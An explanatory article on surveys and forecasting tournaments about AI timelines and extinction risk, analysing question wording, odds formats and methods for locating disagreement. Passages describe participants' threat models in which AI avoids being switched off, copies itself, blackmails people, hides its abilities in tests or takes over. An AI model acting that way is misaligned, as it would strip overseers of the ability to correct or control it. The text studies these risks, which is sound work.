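Nobody seems to have established why. People asked for a year may picture the event and then decide when it happens, while people asked for a probability within twenty years may think of reasons why it might not happen by then. The choice of format moved the combined forecast for every task by 17 years. The forecast moved less between the 2022 and 2023 editions, becoming 13 years earlier, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT and governments began to discuss regulating AI in that time.

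### Four ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts also varied its questions about catastrophe. Assuming that machines can one day do every task, nearly everyone gave a probability for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. Each person then received one of three further questions, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

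| Question in the 2023 survey | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How likely is an extremely bad outcome, if machines can do every task? | 5% | 38% |
| How likely are future AI advances to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 5% | 47% |
| How likely are they to do so within the next 100 years? | 5% | 41% |
| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause it? | 10% | 51% |

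The last row has the highest median, but its median should not be higher than the second row's. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Another is a war fought with AI weapons. A narrower cause can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it. Spelling out how a disaster would happen can make it easier to imagine, and people often mistakenly think that makes it more likely.

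The doubling from 5% to 10% makes the change in answers look bigger than it was, though. People like round numbers, so many say 5% or 10% and few say 7%. When 47% of a group say 10% or more, the median is 5%, and when 51% do, it is 10%, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

Adding "within the next 100 years" also made little difference. Respondents may expect any catastrophe to come within that period, or they may not have thought much about the time limit.

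Grace concludes that the median researcher puts the risk of extinction or something similar at 5% or more, however her team asks the question. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind. Calling the figure a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead, since people may associate extinction and disempowerment with different causes.

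Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question, and cites critics who think preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from the harm AI does now. Grace's data are evidence against part of this criticism. If worried people had inflated the result by replying in greater numbers, the median should be lower among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, but it was also 5%. This comparison doesn't test whether the question itself suggests the risk to people, and those who had never thought about it may be the easiest to influence.

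An open question avoids suggesting an answer. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The team titled its article for Responsible AI UK *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

It sounds as if one team found that AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously and the other found that they don't. But a researcher could tell O’Donovan's team that misinformation worries her most, tell Grace's that extinction is 5% likely, and be consistent. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any of the other ten scenarios on the list. An open question finds out what comes to mind first, and a 5% risk often won't. (Grace also criticises the other team's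 method. Its response rate was 4%, and it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.)

### Percentages and odds

All four AI Impacts questions asked for percentages. As part of a study of existential risk published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, in two formats. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

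Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, points out that a risk of 1 in 15 million is 750,000 times lower than a risk of 5%. With eight billion people alive, a 5% risk means 400 million expected deaths, which would make it the most urgent problem in the world. A risk of 1 in 15 million means about 530 expected deaths and would rank below many rare diseases.

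Expert groups look close together by comparison. In the same study, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction *caused by AI* by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. People treat this eightfold gap as a deep division of opinion.

The institute changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so the result doesn't show which change mattered, though both plausibly did. People who answer in percentages tend to think of whole numbers, which leaves nothing between 0% and 1%. People who have just read about lightning have a new standard for "unlikely". If they feel that extinction must be much rarer than that, they will write down odds of one in millions, though they learned nothing about extinction from the example.

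The experiment raises a problem for AI Impacts, because researchers who say 5% may really mean something minuscule. Grace doubts it. A respondent who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and those can't all be attempts to express a tiny fraction. She adds that she knows of only one study with this result. If odds and examples reliably lowered people's estimates to one in millions, those who had thought about the question for years should have come across enough examples of rare events to lower their own estimates. But researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't.

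This is a good defence of the researchers' 5% but a weaker one of the public's. Many participants in the experiment had probably never considered the probability of extinction before, and it is unclear why their first number should be more trustworthy than their second.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the 23% chance

Nobody could be sure which question the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), had answered. In its first report, in November 2025, the institute said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. Bouchard noticed that the panellists had not given a probability. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal, then worked out that the report had mixed up three questions.

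| Name | Question | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | How likely is rapid progress by 2030? | In effect, the main text of the report |
| Vote question | How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice in 2030? | A footnote |
| Share question | What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030? | The survey |

Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress is 23% likely. To answer the vote question, she must also consider whether the panel will judge correctly. Let p be her probability of rapid progress, a the chance that the panel votes "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the chance that it votes "rapid" if progress isn't. Her answer should be

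p × a + (1 − p) × b

In titotal's example a is 90% and b is 20%, because she thinks the panel is fallible and a little too excitable:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.21 + 0.15 = 36%

Even if she thinks the panel is unbiased, with a 10% chance of being wrong either way, her answer is still 28%. Uncertainty about the panel raises low probabilities and lowers high ones, so with the original 90% and 20%, someone who is 90% sure of rapid progress should answer 83%.

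The same formula also works in reverse. If that expert had answered 23% to the vote question, her own probability of rapid progress would be (0.23 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%. A reader who mistook the 23% for her own probability would overestimate it by a factor of more than five.

The answer to the share question is a predicted share of the panel, not a probability. Bouchard compares it to an election forecast. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Likewise, two panellists could both write 30% even if one is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and the other is 99% sure.

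A panellist who isn't sure how the vote will go also has to know how the institute will score the answer. With slightly rounded versions of titotal's numbers, suppose the expert thinks that 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. If the institute scores her by the square of her error, her best answer is the average:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

If it scores her by the absolute size of the error, her best answer is 20%, the more likely of the two results. The institute squared the error, so an expert with this belief should have answered 35%. Hardly anybody would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and titotal doesn't assume they did. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel has said he misread it. Some of the others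 probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, some may have answered the vote question, and an unknown number answered the question as written. The average of all these answers was 23%.

The institute corrected the report within weeks. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI in 2030 most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show what question the panellists thought they were answering.

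### Questions that someone can score

The institute asked such a roundabout question because it wants to find out over time which experts forecast well, and therefore needs answers it can score. Anyone can count the panel's votes in 2030, even if people disagree about whether progress was rapid.

Ezra Karger, who works on the panel, gave a second reason. The opinion of someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens is worthless, but that person may still be able to predict what colleagues will say, and the institute can reward accurate predictions. Karger also objected that critics were making too much of one question, when several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

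titotal accepts much of this. The disputed question was one of 18, and he didn't claim that the error undermined the rest. But only a handful of the 18 dealt with AI progress in general, and the institute cited this one twice in the post that introduced the panel. Nor can a single question separate Bob's views from his view of the panel. If he says there is a 50% chance that the panel will vote "rapid", he may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it. Or he may think that the panellists are monkeys who will answer at random.

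titotal's solution is to ask more than one question. Panellists would first give their own probability of each scenario, which nobody can score. They would then give the probability that each scenario wins the vote, or the share of the panel that would agree with them if progress really were rapid, and the institute could score those. Two experts who gave the same answer about the vote could then see whether they agreed about AI or only about the panel.

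The Forecasting Research Institute has since used the vote format for other topics, including the 2026 study of AI's economic effects and its question about AGI. Answers to both are at least probabilities, though they still depend on what respondents believe about the panel as well as about AI.

### The best match of three

Bouchard originally complained about the scenarios. Panellists had to predict which of three descriptions their colleagues would choose as the best match, with no option for "none of these". Even the slow scenario, like the one in the economic study, has AI handling half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. AI can also make songs as good as a major label's and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent, and robots make coffee and unload the dishwasher in some homes.

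An expert who expected AI to stall completely would have to choose "slow", as would one who expected exactly these achievements. Bouchard also worries about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards whatever they have just read. Someone who sees these achievements labelled slow progress may conclude that sensible people expect at least that much. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%, and wanted the lowest scenario to be one in which AI barely improves.

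One of the report's co-authors replied that "best matching" covers futures slower or faster than the ones described, and agreed that the institute should have included those words when it presented the results. He said that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey and made the answers worse. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

Those people were more accurate than Bouchard about programming, since AI agents now often complete software jobs that take a skilled person a day. Forecasters on Metaculus, however, did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. A future with superb software and clumsy robots would match the rapid scenario on software and the slow one on robotics, so two panellists who expect that same future could choose different labels because one gives more weight to robotics.

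### Vague questions or unformed beliefs

An answer may change with the wording because the question was vague and people interpreted it differently. Or people may not have had a settled belief, and formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

The LEAP error came mainly from the question. Even if the panellists had precise and stable views about AI progress, the 23% would be just as hard to interpret. The gap between tasks and occupations could come from the questions or from a lack of settled views. Some researchers may picture two different events, while others may never have thought about either and are influenced by having just considered surgeons.

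The difference between naming a year and giving a probability is more revealing, because vagueness about the event can't explain it. AI Impacts divided the sample at random, and both halves read the same definition, including the vague phrase "every task". Yet one half reached a 50% chance in 17 years and the other in 34. Either many AI researchers have no settled distribution over dates, or they have one and can't read numbers off it reliably. Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable".

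Even though answers depend on wording, comparing two years of the same survey is more informative than looking at either year's figure alone. When AI Impacts kept the wording fixed, the predicted dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the later of the two 2023 answers about tasks, 34 years, was sooner than the 37 years the whole sample gave in 2022. So the researchers had come to expect earlier dates, although it is hard to say which dates they expected.

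This instability makes researchers look further apart than they are. Adamczewski estimates that the middle half of them gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048, but some of that range comes from their answering different versions of the question. The instability can also make them look closer than they are. Suppose two researchers in the 2023 survey both gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2043. The first was asked for a year, and her answer is the median for people asked that way. The second was asked for the probability by 2043, and his 50% is well above his group's median of 30%. If he had been asked for a year, he would probably have named one earlier than 2043.

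AI Impacts used only one question format with each person, to avoid confusing them. So no respondent had to choose between "50% by 2043" and "30% by 2043", and the survey can't show which answer they would have kept.

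## What did people with opposite figures find when they compared their views?

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which people spent weeks or months defending their forecasts to others who disagreed. Few participants changed their minds, but the second project showed that the two sides shared more expectations about AI than their P(doom)s suggested.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

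The first project ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and specialists. The specialists included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate such threats rarely state the beliefs they start from. His team wanted to record those beliefs.

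The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. The ratio was larger for extinction, at about eight to one (3% and 0.38%). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much.

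Both groups underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts said 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a check in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved. The experts were closer on the Olympiad, but this is weak evidence that they are also closer on extinction, because someone can correctly predict how well AI will do mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

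### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that discussing them alongside a dozen other topics could not make up for that. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

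The organisers picked eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. They then recruited eleven "concerned" participants whom they expected to put it above 10%, mostly AI safety researchers and others recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far apart experts are in general.

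The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's position.

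They were all forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, under a much stricter definition than Bostrom's or Ord's. Humanity had to go extinct, or the world's population had to fall below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion and stay there for a million years. One sceptic worked out that an economy that small would mean at least 85% of people had died.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
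| --- | --- | --- |
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group ended up with estimates less than half a percentage point apart, so the labels "sceptic" and "concerned" don't describe everyone well.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their figures and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave the news as their reason. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without wiping people out straight away. That brought the figure ten points closer to the sceptics', even though the sceptics weren't expecting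 an AI takeover.

One sceptic found an argument for being more worried by examining his own forecast. He thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his mind, and that if they did, his figure would almost certainly go up. He concluded that it was already too low and multiplied it by ten. (It was still only 0.00001%, and he later raised it again.)

Such a small change is not unusual for this kind of project. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

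### Definition, timing and real disagreement

The concerned group's final median was about 167 times the sceptics'. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked both groups about a wider range of outcomes and a longer period.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
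| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| The same, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| The same, at any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The wider set covers extinction, the loss of half the population, and a world in which AI, or people using it, makes life miserable. "Miserable" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (In 2020–22 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.)

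The definition explains much of the ratio between the groups' figures. With the deadline still at 2100, the wider definition cuts that ratio from 167 to less than five, because the sceptics give a far higher figure. But the groups still disagree about this century. The concerned group's figure rises by more percentage points than the sceptics' does, so the gap grows from about 20 points to about 27.

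The two groups also have different bad outcomes in mind. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable by 2100, for example through a global surveillance state, and a 2.5% chance that AI would have that effect without anyone intending it. These outcomes account for most of the sceptics' 7.6%. The concerned group's medians for them were lower, at 2% and 1%, but that group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, compared with about 0.02% among the sceptics.

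Timing explains why the totals for the whole thousand years are so close. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this result, that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. They just expect most of the danger after 2100. Suppose nothing in the wider set has happened by then, and nobody has learned anything else. The concerned group has 4 points of risk left out of 65, or about 6%. The sceptics have 32 out of about 92, or 35%, so they would now be the worried ones. (This is rough, because medians don't add up properly. The sceptics' three periods add up to nearly 40%, although their median for the whole thousand years was 30%.)

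The sceptics and the concerned group agree less than their similar figures of 30% and 40% suggest. For the period up to 2100, at least, the sceptics are mostly worried about misery and the concerned group about extinction. The two groups also expect most of the risk to fall in different centuries.

Both groups thought powerful AI, which the survey defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, was very likely to arrive by 2100. They disagreed mainly about what would happen after that. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this for another four centuries, and three of them said it would never happen.

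The sceptics argued that the last few percent of tasks could hold AI back for a long time, as they have with self-driving cars, and that power over the physical world would require much better robots. They gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%. The concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development and could act through computers and people it paid or blackmailed.

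They also disagreed about what goals a powerful AI would have. The sceptics thought killing everyone would serve only a small share of its possible goals, while the concerned group thought it could serve most of them, since people might interfere with the AI or use resources it needs. The sceptics put the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity at 1% and the concerned group put it at 32%, so they weren't only disagreeing about whether a few people would survive.

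### Did they understand each other?

At the end, each group wrote down the best arguments on both sides, and their accounts of the sceptics' case were very similar. Both groups mentioned the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of real-world evidence and the many separate things that would have to go wrong. Their accounts of the concerned case overlapped too. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is probably not the main reason for the gap.

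The concerned group's own list began with the point that many things have to go *right* for humanity to survive, but a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version left this out. A concerned participant, whom the report calls Teshi, thought that this explained much of the dispute. Suppose five independent events each have a 50% chance of happening. If all five have to happen for AI to kill everyone, the risk is about 3%, but if all five have to happen for people to survive, the risk is about 97%. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether people survive if one of the events doesn't happen.

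Each group also thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics pointed out that humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans, a cleverer species, reached their continent.

### Value of information

The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their P(doom) if it did. Their P(doom) if it didn't happen can be calculated from those two figures and their overall P(doom).

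The report illustrates a good crux with someone whose P(doom) is 25%. The event has a 20% chance of happening. If it does, P(doom) falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, P(doom) rises to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average is still 25%, as it has to be, but the person expects to end up somewhere else. The expected size of the move is

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

This is the idea behind "value of information", which measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their belief. The report uses logarithms instead of percentage points, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk while a rise from 15% to 18% changes it much less. If p is the old probability and q the new one, the size of a change is

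D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, D is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.0057 if it doesn't:

0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029

On the same scale, an oracle that told this person for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.562. The crux is therefore about 5% as informative as the oracle. That was typical of the best question for a concerned participant, and the best question for a typical sceptic was nearly 10% as informative as an oracle. (Sceptics have less to learn in absolute terms, since an oracle would almost certainly tell them what they already believe.)

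An event that would greatly change someone's P(doom) can still have a low value of information if it is unlikely. The median concerned participant's P(doom) would drop to 2% if careful thinkers mostly agreed by 2030 that someone had solved alignment in principle. But the group gave such agreement only a 5% chance, so they didn't expect to learn much from waiting for it.

Each group's most informative question was about its own allies. The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, would halve their P(doom)s by 2030. Such a change would not alter the median sceptic's own estimate at all. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would raise their estimate of the risk to 5% or more. The participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted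 would change their minds only for a good reason.

Many impressive advances in AI had almost no value of information. One question was whether, by 2030, AI would solve a problem from a short list of famous unsolved ones, including the Collatz conjecture and the remaining Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics put the chance at 20% and the concerned group at 10%, but neither group expected a solution to change its P(doom) much. The median sceptic's P(doom) was 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant would be slightly less worried if AI solved one, at 20% instead of about 24%.

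### Value of discrimination

Both sides can learn a lot from the answer to a question without moving closer together. The report therefore also calculates each question's "value of discrimination", which is how much closer two people expect their views to be once they know the answer. It is negative if they expect to end up further apart.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The report works through this for a sceptic it calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael. For probabilities a and b, its measure of disagreement comes to

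(a − b) × ln(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Disagreement on the log scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| If it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. The report combines these into about 22% by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Their expected disagreement is then

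0.22 × 1.60 + 0.78 × 0.92 ≈ 1.07

This is about 5% less than now. The report gives the reduction as 1.2 out of 22.7 percentage points, though averaging the gaps in the table directly gives closer to 1.0. Either way, at least 94% of the disagreement would remain. This crux was the best available for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than they do now. The expected agreement comes from Yael becoming less worried if years pass without the danger appearing, rather than from both of them moving toward the middle.

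It isn't surprising that no question did better, since events by 2030 are only limited evidence about 2100. Someone whose figure is 0.1% also can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The organisers asked about each event separately, so several surprises together might change people's minds more than the results suggest.

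Participants also disagreed about what the same event would mean. If METR found the dangerous abilities, five concerned participants would raise their P(doom)s by 5 to 20 percentage points, but another, called Ume, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a misaligned AI would probably either take over or be clever enough to hide what it could do, so an AI that demonstrated its abilities in a test was probably friendly.

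Participants were even more sharply split over how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten would be more worried about AI, eight would be less worried and four wouldn't change their figures.

| Concerned participant | Chance of such growth | P(doom) if it happens | P(doom) if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% |

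Vincent took explosive growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella had noticed that the rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she took explosive growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI. This difference matters more to their P(doom)s than their growth forecasts do, but a debate about whether growth will speed up would not have uncovered it.

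### Objections to the definitions

A reader called Ryan, commenting on the institute's summary of the project, mostly shared the concerned group's probabilities but considered extinction about a fifth as likely as other extremely bad outcomes. Ryan estimated that the project's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes to expect from an AI takeover. In a typical case, AI seizes control, perhaps killing billions of people, and leaves the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. The economy booms because AI is running it, and the population never falls below a million, so the outcome doesn't meet the project's definition of an existential catastrophe.

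If Ryan is right about the proportion, someone who puts such catastrophes at 40% would answer the project's question with 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition but couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether humanity had lost its potential or entered a permanent dystopia. Its concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse covered enough of the risk. The institute also noted that the gap remained large on the question about AI killing 60% of people.

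That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the groups disagreed only about whether a few people would survive. It doesn't address Ryan's more peaceful scenarios, in which AI acquires legal rights, earns most of the world's wealth and never needs to kill anybody. The wider set of bad outcomes also excludes these scenarios, because it requires deaths or misery. A future in which AI controlled everything and people lived comfortably would count as a good one in the survey.

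The question about AI displacing humans comes closest to covering such cases, but as Ryan noted, it could also count people handing decisions to AI advisers that faithfully serve their interests. The institute agreed that the question's wording was "highly imperfect". The groups expect very different futures, since their medians are 405 years apart, but that gap doesn't measure how much of either future they would regret.

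The answers about cruxes are also less reliable than their decimal places make them look. The organisers asked twice whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. The concerned group's median P(doom), assuming this happened, was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, which is lower than the group's starting figure. With only eleven people in each group, much of the ranking of cruxes could also be due to chance.

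### Knowledge, evidence and trust

If the sceptics didn't know the arguments, teaching them should have helped. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, gives some support to the idea that sceptics don't know the arguments. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they can't. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and try to avoid being switched off.

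Field suggests starting explanations of AI safety with definitions and basic concepts. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether knowledge makes people worry or whether people who already worry read about the subject. The collaboration is a better test, though a much smaller one. Its sceptics discussed instrumental convergence for weeks and listed it among the best arguments against their own view. Several said it was possible but that nobody had shown it to be likely.

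The sceptics doubted any forecast that depended on several steps of theory, while the concerned participants thought that past cases were a poor guide to something as new as superhuman AI. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. One commenter objected that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on every subject or make an exception for AI because they are attached to the conclusion. Another suggested that they had to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can just point to the past.

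Superforecasters' good records don't show which approach is better here. In one large forecasting project, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast technology many decades ahead.

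## How can two forecasters find out whether they agree?

The sceptics and the concerned participants knew from the start that they disagreed, because their figures were so far apart. Two people who give the same figures may also disagree, but they can't tell from the figures alone.

Nora and Viktor, two invented forecasters, both say "AGI in 2032, P(doom) 20%". To find out whether they agree, they can go through eight steps:

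1. Describe each event so precisely that someone who knew the whole future could say whether it happens.
2. Fix the horizon and the conditions.
3. Give a range of dates for several milestones.
4. Divide 100 points among a shared list of outcomes.
5. Give P(doom) on various assumptions, including that the other person's scenario happens.
6. Forecast things that both will be able to observe within two years.
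7. Say what would change their minds.
8. Say what they would do about the risk.

The two forecasters can write down their answers separately before comparing them, so that neither drifts towards the other's numbers. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning skills, gives the same advice to people looking for the source of a disagreement.

### Events, horizons and milestones

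The first step is to check that the event is clearly defined, using the "clarity test" devised by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. The test involves an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every event and measurement, past and future, but has no judgement. An event is clear if the clairvoyant could say whether it happens without asking what you mean.

"AGI by 2032" fails the test because the clairvoyant knows everything AI systems will do by 2032 but would still have to ask what counts as AGI. "AI that could replace 99% of remote workers" also fails, though less obviously, because the clairvoyant knows only what happens, not what could have happened.

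Nora uses "AGI" for AI that can do almost any office job. To pass the test, she describes a trial in which AI does 1,000 randomly chosen office jobs for a month each, and at least 900 of the employers rate it as highly as the person who usually does the job. Her event is that somebody publishes such a result. Viktor uses "AGI" for AI that can take over AI research. His event is that people choose fewer than 1% of the experiments at a leading AI company for three months in a row. (They would also have to list the leading companies.)

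For doom, they estimate the probability by 2100, without conditions. Viktor had been assuming that somebody builds AGI, but he thinks this is so likely by 2100 that his figure is still 20% without the assumption. Both give all-things-considered views and define doom as extinction, permanent collapse, or a permanent loss of control to AI or a small group of people.

Next, they give the years by which they think each milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

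| Milestone | Nora | Viktor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes over AI research | 2028, 2030, 2038 | 2029, 2032, 2045 |
| AI passes the office trial | 2029, 2032, 2045 | 2031, 2038, 2065 |
| The world economy grows by 15% in a single year | 2031, 2037, after 2100 | 2045, after 2100, after 2100 |

Nora and Viktor both gave 2032 by coincidence. It is Nora's median for office work and Viktor's for AI research. Their medians are two years apart for AI research, six for office work, and more than sixty for explosive growth, which neither had mentioned when giving a date for AGI.

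### The distance between two forecasts

Nora and Viktor then divide 100 points among eight outcomes for the period to 2100. The first four count as doom.

| Outcome | Nora | Viktor | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned AI kills everyone | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| People use AI in a war or an attack that ends civilisation for good | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Misaligned AI takes control for good, and people survive | 3 | 2 | 1 |
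| A small group uses AI to rule everyone else for good | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| No doom, and AI causes explosive growth | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| No doom, and AI changes the economy gradually | 12 | 55 | 43 |
| No doom, because governments block advanced AI | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Anything else that isn't doom | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Both columns have 20 points of doom. To measure how far apart the whole lists are, write pᵢ for Nora's points in row i and qᵢ for Viktor's:

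distance = ½ × the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all the rows

The differences add up to 114, so the distance is 57. This means Nora would have to move 57 of her 100 points to turn her list into Viktor's. The formula halves the sum because each point she moves reduces the difference in two rows, the one it leaves and the one it joins. The distance ranges from 0 for identical lists to 100 for lists with no overlap.

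The distance is also the largest gap between Nora's and Viktor's probabilities for any combination of these rows. They differ most on whether one of the four outcomes to which Nora gives more points will happen, which she puts at 80% and he puts at 23%.

If they merged the rows into "doom" and "no doom", both would have 20 and 80, and the distance would be 0. People who compare only their P(doom)s are using this two-row list. Merging rows can hide a disagreement but can't create one, because differences within a merged row can partly or wholly cancel out.

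Only 14 of the 57 points come from the doom rows. The other 43 come from futures that go well, where Nora mostly expects explosive growth and Viktor mostly expects gradual change. Someone who cares only about avoiding doom might ignore those 43 points. They have to make that choice themselves, because the formula gives a point moved from extinction to dictatorship the same weight as a point moved from fast growth to slow growth.

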